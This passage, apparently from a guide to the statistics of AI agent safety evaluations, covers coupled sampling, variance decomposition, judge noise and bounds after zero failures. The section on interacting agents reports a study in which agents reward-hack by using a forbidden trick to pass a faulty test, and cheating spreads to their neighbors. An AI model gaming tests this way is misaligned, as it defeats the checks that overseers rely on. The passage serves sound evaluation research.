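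In experiments with Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, coupling needed 40% fewer samples to estimate the difference in accuracy on computer science questions with the same error. The two models answered the same questions with or without coupling, so the saving came only from sharing the random numbers. The saving reached 75% for the most similar pairs of models. For very different models, the scores were almost uncorrelated and coupling saved nothing. Coupling saved at least 10% of samples for about 40% of pairs of Qwen models on the computer science questions, 61% on school mathematics and 32% on short programs. Coupling therefore helps a developer comparing two versions of one model much more than an evaluator comparing rival products.

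### Rankings that depend on the sampling

Coupling leaves each model's average score unchanged, but it can change how often one model beats another. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two equally common questions. A model wins a comparison when it answers correctly and its opponent doesn't.

| Model | Correct on question 1 | Correct on question 2 | Average correct | Win rate, independent | Win rate, coupled |
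|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 100% | 70.0% | 15.45% | 5.25% |
| B | 48% | 90% | 69.0% | 15.68% | 2.25% |
| C | 50% | 89% | 69.5% | 16.23% | 3.00% |

Independent sampling ranks C first and A last, while coupled sampling ranks A first and B last. More samples would not change either ranking, because both are based on exact win rates. On question 1, B and C are both close to 50%, so they often beat each other by luck when the draws are independent. Coupling turns most of those lucky wins into ties.

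With only two models, the order can't change, because coupling removes equal numbers of wins and losses. For the same reason, ranking all three by wins minus losses gives A, C, B under either kind of sampling, which is also the order of their average scores. Coupling therefore doesn't distort a ranking by failure rates, but it could change one based only on how often a judge picks an agent's transcript as the safer of two.

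Corvelo Benz and colleagues also compared models on 500 questions that people had put to chatbots, using ten seeds and GPT-4o as the judge. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model tied for first place with a compressed copy of itself under independent sampling, but came first alone under coupled sampling.

### How much survives in long outputs

These experiments used short answers, but runs of the same agent often diverge within a few tokens. Coupling two agents delays the divergence but doesn't prevent it. If two versions that share noise still pick different tokens 0.1% of the time, they have only a 14% chance of being identical after 2,000 tokens. Once they diverge, a single extra word in one run shifts all its later tokens to new positions, so matching words no longer get the same noise.

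Outcomes can remain correlated after the texts diverge, especially if an early choice decides the result. In *Scoring What Matters*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) compared a small Qwen model with three later versions of itself, from different stages of further training, on open-ended questions with longer answers of up to 768 tokens. Sharing noise token by token reduced the standard error of the differences to 83–88% of its value under independent sampling. Since the number of samples needed is proportional to the square of the standard error, this saves roughly a quarter to a third of the samples.

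A second method worked better. It draws a complete answer from the original model and compares the probabilities that the two versions assign to it. If the later version's probability is at least as high, the method reuses the answer. If it is only 70% as high, the method reuses the answer 70% of the time and otherwise draws a new one from the answers that are more likely under the later version than under the original. This preserves each version's distribution exactly. It reduced the standard error by 23–28%, so the same precision requires 40–49% fewer samples.

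However, the overlap between versions shrank quickly with training. After 10 training steps, both versions had given 60–80% of the distinct answers, which therefore dropped out of the comparison. After 250 steps, only 6–7% dropped out. None of these answers involved tools, and an agent's rollout can be many times longer, so the savings for agents could be much smaller.

### Sharing the environment

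Two agents can share the environment's randomness more easily than the randomness in the model's token choices, even when the models are hosted. In *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026), a small tool-using agent handled customer requests in a simulated office where tools often failed or returned outdated data. For each of 16 tasks, Sakib drew eight fault schedules and ran the agent eight times on each. The schedule explained 33–38% of the variance in success before training and 44–53% after.

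If two agents responded to faults in the same way, sharing the schedule would reduce the variance of their difference by the same percentages. The experiment was a favorable case, because Sakib chose faults that would matter and about three quarters of runs had at least one. If the tools in a safety test rarely fail, sharing their failures will reduce the variance only a little. The experiment also compared rollouts of a single agent, for use in training, so it doesn't directly measure how much sharing helps when comparing two agents' failure rates.

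*ERRAND* (2026), a study of agents' memory, compares agents in shared environments. The seed fixes what happens in the simulated world, while the model's sampling stays random. For each seed, both agents run on the same machine. The study bases its claims on differences between the two agents on the same seed, never on single runs.

### A separate stream for each source of randomness

Giving two environments the same seed doesn't guarantee that the same events happen in both. Suppose the random number generator decides at each tool call whether the tool works, and its first two results are "works" and "fails". The old agent creates the calendar entry immediately, and the call works. The new agent is more careful and first checks who can see the calendar. That check uses up the first result, so its attempt to create the entry gets the second and fails.

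Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, describe this problem in simulated epidemics. Suppose a simulation includes a vaccine that has no effect. The program still draws a random number for each vaccinated person to decide whether the vaccine works, and those extra draws shift all later ones. Different people then fall ill, although the disease itself is unchanged.

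Wright and Ramsay's experiments suggest a partial solution, which is to give each source of randomness its own stream of numbers and share every stream between the policies. This usually reduced variance the most. But an extra event still changes which numbers the later events in the same stream receive.

Buffalo and colleagues go further and compute each random number from the seed and the name of the event, so the order of events no longer matters. Sakib's simulator does the same, naming each event by the tool, the record it acts on and how many times that combination has occurred. The name leaves out free text, so an agent can't avoid a fault by rewording its request. In the calendar example, the first attempt to create Quinn's entry would either fail for both agents or work for both, whatever they had done before.

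A safety evaluation can treat its main sources of randomness as follows.

- The *scenario* includes names, dates, files and the starting state. The software draws these before the rollout and gives both agents the same ones.
- A *simulated user* is often another language model. Both agents can face the same character with the same hidden facts, and the user's sampling noise can depend on the turn number. The user's replies will still differ once the agents write different messages.
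- *Environment events* include tool failures and incoming mail. Tool failures can depend on the tool, the record and the attempt, and mail can depend on the simulated time.
- The *agent's own sampling* can share noise by step and token position if the evaluator runs both models. Agents built on the same model can also share stored responses, as two namespaces in Cache Saver do.

Each of these streams should also depend on the pair's number, so that every pair gets new draws. Reusing one fault schedule for all of an agent's rollouts would make their outcomes depend on each other. If the schedule explains 35% of the variance in outcomes, eight rollouts on the same schedule estimate the agent's failure rate only as precisely as 2.3 independent ones.

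The useless vaccine example also suggests a way to test the software. An evaluator can insert a harmless extra call, such as asking for the time, into a scripted run and check that all later tool failures and messages stay the same. Any change means the streams are not properly separate, but even if nothing changes, some other sequence of calls could still cause a mismatch.

### Measuring the gain in a pilot

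An evaluator should measure the gain for agents before relying on it, because theory can't guarantee one. *Antithetic Variates, Common Random Numbers and Optimal Computer Time Allocation in Simulation* recommends this for simulations in general. It compares common random numbers, antithetic variates (which pair each draw with its opposite), and a combination of the two. None of the three is always best, so the paper's procedure starts with pilot runs of both systems to estimate which method gives the smallest variance.

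A simple pilot for two agents might run 40 scenarios with five shared seeds each, giving 200 pairs. Suppose the old agent fails in 20 pairs, the new one in 12, and both in 10. If the outcomes were independent, we would expect 200 × 0.10 × 0.06 = 1.2 joint failures. Putting the observed rates into the covariance formula gives the 40% from the earlier example.

Some of that gain may come from sharing scenarios, since both agents will tend to fail the hard ones. To separate this from the effect of sharing the other random draws, the evaluator can re-pair the existing rollouts within each scenario, for example by matching the old agent's rollout on seed 1 with the new agent's on seed 2. If re-pairing lowers the average number of joint failures from 10 to 8, sharing scenarios alone reduces the variance of a pair's difference to 54% of its value under independent sampling, and sharing the other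 draws as well reduces it to 40%. If the average stays at 10, sharing the other draws has not reduced the variance any further.

Small pilots can mislead when failures are rare. With 50 pairs and a 5% chance of a joint failure in each, about 8% of pilots would contain no joint failures. Scenarios in which both agents fail fairly often show the correlation more clearly, though the gain from sharing draws may differ on other scenarios. If the pilot shows no correlation, the evaluator loses almost nothing by keeping the shared draws, but has little reason to work on more elaborate ones.

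### Analyzing the pairs

The analysis has to compare the two agents within each pair. Suppose the main test has 500 pairs, each on its own scenario, with the outcomes in exactly the expected proportions. Both agents fail in 25 pairs, only the old one in 25, only the new one in 5, and neither in 445. The evaluator computes the difference for each pair (old minus new), which is 1, 0 or −1, and applies the usual confidence interval formula for a mean to the 500 differences. The old agent's failure rate is 4 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9 to 6.1 points.

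Treating the same data as two independent samples would give an interval from 0.6 to 7.4 points, which loses the precision gained by sharing random numbers. If the outcomes were negatively correlated, the same mistake would make the interval too narrow.

Only the 30 pairs with different outcomes provide evidence about which agent is safer. If the agents had equal failure rates, each would be equally likely to be the one that failed in any of these pairs. A split at least as uneven as 25 to 5 would then occur about 0.03% of the time. This calculation is the exact McNemar test, which is more reliable than the interval when few pairs differ.

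Ignoring the pairing in the analysis can hide an effect. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, simulated an economy of 100 households in which software learned a tax policy, with and without a universal basic income. Both versions ran on the same 22 seeds. When the software aimed for both growth and equality, the basic income lowered a standard index of wealth inequality by 0.039. The paired analysis gave an interval for the change from −0.052 to −0.027. The analysis that ignored the pairing gave −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

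The correlation between paired results in that study, which is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. Agents' failures are unlikely to be so strongly correlated. In the example with failure rates of 10% and 6%, the correlation is 0.62 and could not exceed 0.76 even if every failure of the new agent coincided with one of the old agent's.

Comparing three or more agents on the same draws is harder because the differences between them all depend on each other. *Control-variate models of common random numbers for multiple comparisons with the best* (1993) notes that exact statistical statements about all the systems at once are typically impossible without further assumptions. *Analyzing Simulation Experiments with Common Random Numbers* fits a regression that allows for the covariances between runs. A simpler, more cautious method is to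 compute a separate paired interval for each comparison at a higher confidence level. With three comparisons, 98.3% intervals give at least 95% confidence that all three are right, provided each interval achieves its stated confidence level.

### No gain for one agent's failure rate

Using the same draws for two agents adds no information about either agent's failure rate. In the 500 pairs, the old agent failed 50 times, which gives an interval from 7.4% to 12.6%. The new agent failed 30 times, which gives 3.9% to 8.1%. The same counts from independent draws would give the same intervals, because the covariance between the agents is not part of either agent's variance.

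These two intervals overlap, even though the paired analysis clearly shows that the new agent fails less often. Checking whether separate intervals overlap is therefore a poor way to compare agents tested with the same random numbers.

Sharing random numbers makes some estimates less precise. An evaluator who wants the average failure rate of the two agents adds their results instead of subtracting them, so the covariance term changes sign. In the example, the variance of that average is 60% higher than with independent draws. Sharing also doesn't reduce the number of rollouts the new agent needs to support a claim that it fails less than once in a thousand rollouts.

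## Separating the sources of variation

An estimated failure rate can be wrong because the agent had lucky rollouts or because the evaluator happened to pick easy scenarios. Running the same scenarios again reduces only the error from lucky rollouts, so it helps to know how large each error is before spending more money. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) brought the standard statistical treatment of this problem to language models, treating the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger, unseen set of possible questions.

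### The law of total variance

Suppose an evaluator draws n scenarios at random from a large population and runs m independent rollouts of each. Scenario i has failure rate p_i. The *between-scenario variance*, σ_b², is the variance of p_i across the population. The outcome of a single rollout of scenario i has variance p_i(1 − p_i), and the *within-scenario variance*, σ_w², is the average of this variance over the population.

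By the law of total variance, one rollout of a randomly drawn scenario has variance σ_b² + σ_w². Averaging m rollouts per scenario divides only σ_w² by m, while averaging over n scenarios divides everything by n. The variance of the estimated failure rate is therefore

Var(p̂) = (σ_b² + σ_w²/m) / n

In a population where half the scenarios never fail and half fail 20% of the time, the overall failure rate is 10%. Each scenario's rate differs from that by 10 percentage points, so the between-scenario variance, σ_b², is 0.1² = 0.01. The within-scenario variance is 0 for the scenarios that never fail and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the others, so the average, σ_w², is 0.08. With 50 scenarios, the standard errors are as follows.

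| Rollouts per scenario | Total rollouts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 4.2 points |
| 10 | 500 | 1.9 points |
| 100 | 5,000 | 1.5 points |
| No limit | No limit | 1.4 points |

With 50 scenarios, going from 10 to 100 rollouts per scenario takes 4,500 more rollouts and lowers the standard error by less than half a point. Running 100 scenarios ten times each takes 1,000 rollouts in total and gives a standard error of 1.3 points, which is lower than 50 scenarios can reach with any number of rollouts.

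### What fixed sampling hides

If a reused seed or a cache makes the ten rollouts of each of the 50 scenarios identical, the measured within-scenario variance is zero, and further rollouts seem unnecessary.

The estimate still includes the randomness of sampling a rollout, so its standard error is 4.2 points, the same as with one rollout per scenario. Calculating the standard error from the 50 scenario averages still gives the correct figure. But an analyst who wants the failure rate on exactly these 50 scenarios would use the within-scenario variance and report a standard error of zero, when the true value is √(0.08/50), or 4.0 points.

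Setting the temperature to zero can turn within-question variance into between-question variance. Miller gives an example with true-or-false questions, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. With sampling, the between-question variance is 1/12 and the within-question variance is 1/6. At temperature zero, decoding is greedy and always picks the likelier answer, so the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. The within-question variance falls to zero and the between-question variance rises to 1/4. With one answer per question, the total variance is 1/4 under either method. Averaging repeated answers can bring that total down toward 1/12 with sampling, but can't reduce it with greedy decoding. If the chances are spread from 1/3 to 1 instead, greedy decoding also raises the average score from 67% to 75%.

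Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found the same trade-off in real comparisons between models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the noise came from sampling the answers at temperature 0.8 and from the choice of questions at 0.2, while the total was about the same.

### These scenarios, or the population behind them

If a claim concerns only the 50 scenarios in the test, their failure rates are fixed numbers and the between-scenario variance drops out. The variance of the estimate is then σ_w²/(nm), with σ_w² averaged over those 50. In the example with ten rollouts each, the standard error is 1.3 points for a claim about these scenarios and 1.9 for a claim about the population. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that more rollouts can make the error for a fixed benchmark arbitrarily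 small, but uncertainty about other tasks would remain even if the benchmark's failure rates were known exactly.

A developer checking whether an update broke anything on a fixed test suite only needs a claim about that suite. A company that says its agent leaks personnel information in fewer than 2% of office tasks is making a broader claim about office tasks in general.

Even the narrower error can be large. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) collected 50 rollouts of each of 54 robot task variants, then drew six rollouts per variant 10,000 times to simulate a smaller test. The middle 95% of scores ran from 30.65 to 38.51, although the tasks never changed. The spread between epochs in the coding-agent study also reflects only this narrower error, so it understates the uncertainty about coding tasks in general.

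The broader claim depends on the scenarios being roughly a random sample. *BARC-Bench* is not a random sample of office work, and extra rollouts won't make it one. Treating related scenarios as independent can also make the standard error too small. Miller examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, where the correct standard error was three times the one that treated the questions as independent. Ten variations on the calendar scenario with Quinn are not fully independent either, so the evaluator should compute the standard error from groups of related scenarios.

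### Intraclass correlation and the effective number of rollouts

The *intraclass correlation* is the share of a single rollout's variance that comes from differences between scenarios:

ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

ρ is also the correlation between two rollouts of the same scenario, since the scenario is all they have in common. In the example, ρ is 0.01/0.09, or 0.11. A second rollout of a scenario is unsafe 20% of the time if the first was unsafe and 8.9% of the time if the first was safe. For yes-or-no outcomes like these, ρ is the difference between those two probabilities.

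*Unsatz* (2026), a benchmark of scientific discovery in simulated worlds, reports both forms. Two agents tried each of 80 worlds three times. Later attempts succeeded 70% of the time when the first had succeeded and 6% of the time when it had failed, a gap of 64 points. The two agents' intraclass correlations were 0.66 and 0.69. Two stronger agents, tested on fewer worlds, had correlations of 0.45 and 0.55.

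Writing the variance formula in terms of ρ gives

Var(p̂) = (σ_b² + σ_w²) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / (nm)

Without the factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ, this would be the variance for nm rollouts that each had a scenario of their own. The *effective number of rollouts* per scenario is therefore

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For claims about the population of scenarios, ten rollouts of one scenario in the example provide as much information as single rollouts of five different scenarios. This makes 500 rollouts on 50 scenarios as informative as 250 rollouts on 250 scenarios. The effective number of rollouts per scenario can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 9 here. When ρ is 0.66, the effective number is 1.3 for three rollouts and only 1.5 for an unlimited number. Copies have a ρ of 1, so their effective number is always one. For a claim about the tested scenarios alone, every independent rollout counts in full.

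Treating every rollout as a separate scenario can badly understate the standard error. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 rollouts on each of 20 tasks, with the tasks' success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. The correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points, but treating all 400 rollouts as independent gave 2.5.

### Estimating the two variances

The average of p̂_i(1 − p̂_i) × m/(m − 1) across scenarios estimates σ_w². The variance of the scenario averages, minus σ_w²/m, estimates σ_b². Both estimates need at least two rollouts per scenario.

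The subtraction is easy to forget, and it matters most when m is small. Scenario averages differ partly because the scenarios differ and partly by chance. With two rollouts per scenario in the example, the averages have a variance of 0.01 + 0.08/2 = 0.05, five times the true between-scenario variance. Without the subtraction, the intraclass correlation would be 0.38 instead of 0.11.

Adding more scenarios doesn't remove this bias. Wang tested this on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, treating the results from about 1,000 answers per problem as the true values. With five answers per problem and no correction, the estimated between-question variance of the difference between two models was off by about 70%, even for samples of 2,000 problems.

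### Agents on GAIA and FRAMES

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured the intraclass correlation on two benchmarks in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each of the 165 questions in GAIA, which need reasoning and tools and have three levels of difficulty. They also ran eight models 64 times on 50 of the 824 questions in FRAMES, which tests whether a model can find and combine facts from several documents.

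The table below gives the GAIA results. The last column follows from the published variances, since two runs of a question disagree with probability 2σ_w² on average.

| GAIA level and model | Accuracy | Intraclass correlation | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 16% |
| Level 1, GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 11% |
| Level 2, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 12% |
| Level 2, GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 13% |
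| Level 3, GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 9% |
| Level 3, GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 19% |

On FRAMES, the correlation ranged from 0.496 for GPT-5 with search to 0.735 for GPT-4o with search.

The last column suggests that GPT-5 is less consistent than GPT-4o on level 3, since its runs disagree about twice as often. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 is much more consistent, because they read a low intraclass correlation as a sign of an inconsistent agent. But GPT-4o gets almost every level 3 question wrong, so its runs rarely disagree. Its correlation is low because the questions hardly differ in difficulty for it.

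The intraclass correlation can be misleading in safety work. An agent that fails 1% of the time on every scenario has an intraclass correlation of zero, although two of its rollouts agree 98% of the time. Reporting both the between-scenario and within-scenario variances is better than reporting only their ratio.

Mustahsan and colleagues also found that the correlation fell as they added trials, from 0.428 with two trials to 0.304 with 64 for GPT-4o on level 3. They recommend 8 to 16 trials for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex ones. But their formula omits the subtraction described above, and in five of the six rows the missing term predicts the two-trial value to within 0.01. With the correction, most of the drop should disappear, and two or four trials would be enough given enough questions.

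Their confidence intervals, however, account for the grouping of trials by question. Their general formula for the standard error treats all trials as independent, which would give GPT-4o a margin of about 1.2 points on level 3. They report a margin of 5.6 points, which is what the 26 question averages give.

### Why comparisons benefit more from repeated rollouts

In most rows of the GAIA table, differences between questions account for more than half the variance. That favors adding questions over adding trials when the aim is to estimate one agent's score. In a comparison of two agents on the same scenarios, much of the difference in difficulty cancels. For m rollouts per agent, Miller gives the variance of the estimated difference as

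(ω² + σ_A²/m + σ_B²/m) / n

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the two agents' within-scenario variances and ω² is the variance, across scenarios, of the gap between their failure rates. If both agents find the same scenarios hard, ω² is small.

Wang measured these terms for all pairs of models on many benchmarks, using millions of answers. On MATH500, the standard error from sampling answers was typically about twice the standard error from the choice of questions. When two training runs that started from the same model were compared on 500 software problems, the sampling error was about six times as large as the question error. With one answer per problem, the gap between those two runs was 1.7 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Averaging the results over five successive stages of training raised the gap to 3.5 standard errors.

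Wang also offers a rule of thumb for published scores without error bars. With one answer per question, the standard error of the difference between two models is usually close to √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy of either model and n is the number of questions. On a test of 164 programming problems with accuracy near 50%, that is 4 points, so a gap of less than about 8 points may be luck. Pairing the questions and averaging many answers reduced the detectable gap to 2–4 points. Wang's data are all about accuracy, so the rule is untested for unsafe actions that happen in a few percent of rollouts.

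### The best number of rollouts per scenario

Writing and checking a new scenario costs money, while another rollout of an existing one costs only computing time. Let c_s be the cost of adding a scenario and c_r the cost of a rollout. A budget C then pays for n = C/(c_s + m·c_r) scenarios, and substituting this into the variance formula gives

Var(p̂) = (σ_b² + σ_w²/m)(c_s + m·c_r) / C

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on m. One is σ_b²·c_r·m, which grows with m, and the other is σ_w²·c_s/m, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

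m = √( (σ_w²/σ_b²) × (c_s/c_r) )

In the example, σ_w² is eight times σ_b². If a new scenario costs as much as eight rollouts, the best m is √(8 × 8), or 8. A budget that would pay for 800 rollouts then covers 50 scenarios with eight rollouts each and gives a standard error of 2.0 points. The choice of m doesn't have to be exact. With the same budget, four or 16 rollouts per scenario give a standard error of about 2.1 points, and two or 32 give 2.5.

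When adding scenarios takes no extra resources, the formula gives the lowest error with as few rollouts per scenario as possible. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same result for prompts and responses. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs, in which using 100 questions with four trials each makes the standard error 68% smaller than using 10 questions with 40 trials each. They assume that σ_b² is five times σ_w², a higher ratio than any they measured, but even at the lowest correlation they measured, the reduction would be 61%. An evaluator who runs each scenario once can still estimate the within-scenario variance by repeating only a random subset.

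Once the scenarios are fixed, giving some of them more rollouts than others can help. In *AgentLens* (2026), a coding agent ran five times on each of 32 test points. It passed every time on 15 and failed every time on one, so all the observed variation between repeated runs came from the other 16. *Position* (2025) proposes running every question a few times, then dividing the remaining runs among the questions in proportion to their estimated standard deviations. This is an old survey method called Neyman allocation.

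That procedure needs a safeguard for rare failures. A scenario with a 20% failure rate shows no failures in five pilot runs 33% of the time. Its estimated standard deviation is then zero, so it gets no further rollouts and keeps an estimated failure rate of zero. The scenarios that failed in the pilot get many more rollouts, so their estimates settle near 20%. Averaged over all scenarios with a 20% failure rate, the estimate would approach 13%. The evaluator can avoid this bias by giving every scenario some rollouts in the second round and computing the failure rates from that round alone.

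### Noise from the judge

If the judge might label the same transcript differently a second time, its noise is included in the measured within-scenario variance. The standard error is still correct, because each new rollout also gets a new label, but the agent looks less consistent than it is.

Labeling the same transcript several times with the judge's cache off isolates the judge's share of the variance, since the agent's behavior can't change between labels. The judge's variance is half the rate at which two labels disagree. In the running example, if two labels of a transcript disagree 4% of the time, the judge contributes 0.02 of the 0.08 and the agent contributes the other 0.06.

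Extra labels reduce only the judge's share of the variance, while new rollouts reduce both shares, but labels are usually cheaper. The square-root rule again gives the best number of labels per transcript. With these variances and a rollout that costs as much as 12 labels, that number is √((0.02/0.06) × 12), or 2. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a similar rule for dividing a budget between cheap judge scores and expensive trusted ones.

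In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) had three AI products answer 120 questions about office documents three times, and a panel of three judge models grade each set of answers three times. The standard deviation of the overall score was 0.25 to 0.45 points between sets of answers and 0.15 to 0.18 points between gradings of the same set. They conclude that money is better spent on new answers than on new gradings. They base each product's confidence interval on its three sets of answers rather than its nine gradings. This gives GPT-5.5 a margin of error of 1.11 points. Treating the nine gradings as independent would have given about 0.3.

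Other judges are much noisier. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small older models scored the same answers 50 times, and 44.7% of the variance in scores came from the judges giving the same answer different scores. Scores on a fine scale can vary more this way than a choice between safe and unsafe.

Repeated labels from the same judge can't reveal mistakes it makes every time. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, compared ten runs of one judge with single runs of three different judges. Scores varied two to four times as much between judges as within one. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman et al., 2026) had five models judge one another and found that a single judge's top-ranked model differed from the one ranked first by the panel's average in 51% of trials. Rotating the five judges over the answers cut this to 20% with the same number of judge calls. However, the panel's average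 is only a reference point, since it retains any bias that all five judges share.

Consistent errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose a judge catches every unsafe rollout but also flags 1% of safe ones. An agent that fails in 0.1% of rollouts will appear to fail in about 1.1% of them. Running more rollouts will make this estimate more precise but won't remove the error.

### When agents interact

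Agents that read each other's work don't produce independent outcomes, even if each has its own seed and a fresh context. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents solving programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that only a forbidden trick could pass it. Each of the twelve networks had 256 agents, and every agent saw the code its six neighbors had written in the previous round. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did, leaving 191 live agents.

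Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. An early cheat can therefore raise the rate across a whole network, and a network where cheating does not spread will look safe throughout. The network is the independent unit. If outcomes within a network had an intraclass correlation of only 0.05, its 191 live agents would provide about as much information as 18 independent ones.

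Vaid's comparison of two network layouts illustrates the loss of statistical power. In networks where an agent's neighbors were also neighbors of each other, 26% of agents cheated, compared with 34% in networks with random links. With only 400 independent agents on each side, this eight-point gap would be about 2.5 standard errors and would be statistically significant by the usual test. But Vaid notes that the design had little power to detect the difference, even though the experiment counted 9,167 agents. That total counts each live agent once in each of four rounds, which is a further source of dependence.

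Favorable results need the same caution. On a second programming problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. By Vaid's counts, these were the live agents in four networks over four rounds, all working on the same problem, so the result is much weaker evidence of safety than 3,055 separate rollouts would be.

Most of Vaid's other experiments avoid the difficulty by showing each agent a prepared record of its teammates' work. The agents can't influence one another, so each is a separate rollout. They still share problems, typically with six agents on each of 14 problems in every condition, and Vaid's tests compare the conditions problem by problem. For a claim about programming problems in general, an intraclass correlation of 0.3 would make the 84 agents in a condition equivalent to about 34 independent ones.

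To estimate how often cheating takes hold in a live network, the evaluator has to restart the whole network repeatedly with new random draws, record one cheating rate per run, and compute the standard error from those rates. Adding agents to a network doesn't replace repeated runs, and it may also change the behavior under test, since cheating can start in more places and spread farther in a larger network.

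## How many independent rollouts a low failure rate needs

If the calendar agent stays safe in all of 3,000 fresh rollouts, its failure rate may still be above zero. The usual confidence interval doesn't reflect this possibility, because its width is zero when every label agrees. An evaluation that finds no failures has a *clean result*. A clean result can support a claim that the failure rate is below some limit, which depends on how many independent rollouts the evaluator ran.

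### The bound after zero failures

An agent with failure rate p stays safe in n independent rollouts with probability (1 − p)^n. For an upper bound with 95% confidence, the evaluator finds the rate at which a clean result would have a probability of only α = 5%:

(1 − p)^n = α, so p = 1 − α^(1/n)

If 3,000 independent rollouts produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, a set of 3,000 would include at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Bounding the rate at p with confidence 1 − α takes n = ln α / ln(1 − p) rollouts without a failure, rounded up. At 95% confidence, a bound of 1% takes 299 rollouts, 0.1% takes 2,995 and 0.01% takes 29,956.

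When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularized this *rule of three* in a 1983 medical article, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) repeats the article's example of an injection that radiologists give before a scan. The standard injection causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in 167. For the new injection, the rule gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%. This is twelve times the known risk of the standard injection, so the absence of reactions in 167 patients doesn't show that the new one is safer.

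*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule of three to surgeons reporting operations without a single complication, but only for more than 30 cases. At 50 rollouts the rule gives 6%, close to the exact bound of 5.8%, but at 10 it gives 30% instead of 25.9%.

*The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* corrects the mistake of reading the 3 in the rule as the most failures the next n rollouts can contain. An agent whose failure rate is exactly 3/n will fail more than three times in the next n rollouts about 35% of the time. The rule's bound is one-sided. Some software instead reports the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, which is about 3.7/n and needs 368 clean rollouts to reach a limit of 1%.

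### When some rollouts fail

An evaluation with one failure can still support a low limit, but it needs more rollouts. The *exact binomial* bound, or Clopper–Pearson bound, extends the same reasoning to evaluations with failures. After k failures in n rollouts, the bound is the failure rate at which the probability of k or fewer failures would be 5%. A spreadsheet can compute it as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. The table gives the number of rollouts needed for 95% confidence.

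| Limit on the failure rate | No failures | One failure | Two failures | Five failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 1,049 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 | 10,511 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 | 105,128 |

The first failure raises the estimated rate from zero to 1/n, but the upper bound only from about 3/n to 4.7/n. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) use the exact bound to decide whether to accept control software they can't inspect. Their looser standard, 90% confidence in a failure rate below 5%, requires 45 runs if none fail and 132 if three do.

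A test that allows no failures needs the fewest rollouts, but it often rejects good agents. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.2% is well below a limit of 1%, yet it gets through 299 rollouts without a failure only 55% of the time. A test that runs 1,049 rollouts and allows up to five failures passes the same agent 98% of the time. Both tests pass an agent at the 1% limit no more than 5% of the time, so the only benefit of the extra 750 rollouts is that the test rejects fewer good agents.

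### What the bound assumes

In the formula, n is the number of *independent* rollouts. Suppose 3,000 clean rollouts consist of 50 distinct trajectories, each of which a cache has repeated 60 times. Then n is 50, and the bound is 5.8%, not 0.1%. Published counts can mislead in a similar way. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results from AI developers. One of OpenAI's results came from repeated rollouts of a single task, and one of Anthropic's counted tasks on which the model had 30 attempts each, so neither count can be used as the number of independent trials.

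The bound also assumes that every rollout tests the same system. If the provider updates the model halfway through 3,000 clean rollouts, only 1,500 of them tested the current version, and the bound on its failure rate is 0.2%. Repairs have the same effect. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, so evidence from before the fix counts only as far as the developer can be sure that the fix introduced no new fault. It is usually safest to restart the count after any change.

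A claim about general use requires scenarios sampled from the population of interest. If the test omits a kind of request that makes up 10% of real use, a clean result places no limit on how often those requests go wrong. With 3,000 clean rollouts, the bound on the failure rate is 0.1% for the other 90% of requests, so the overall bound is 0.9 × 0.1% + 10%, or about 10.1%.

Random sampling of scenarios solves that problem, but the sample can still contain too few scenarios. Suppose the 3,000 rollouts are fully independent and cover 50 randomly chosen scenarios with 60 rollouts each. If 5.8% of all scenarios always fail and the rest never do, a random sample of 50 will include none of the failing ones 5% of the time, and repeating the same 50 can't reveal that any were missed. Unless the evaluator knows something about how much scenarios differ, the bound for the population is 5.8% again,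 even without a cache. Running 3,000 different scenarios once each would lower the bound to 0.1%.

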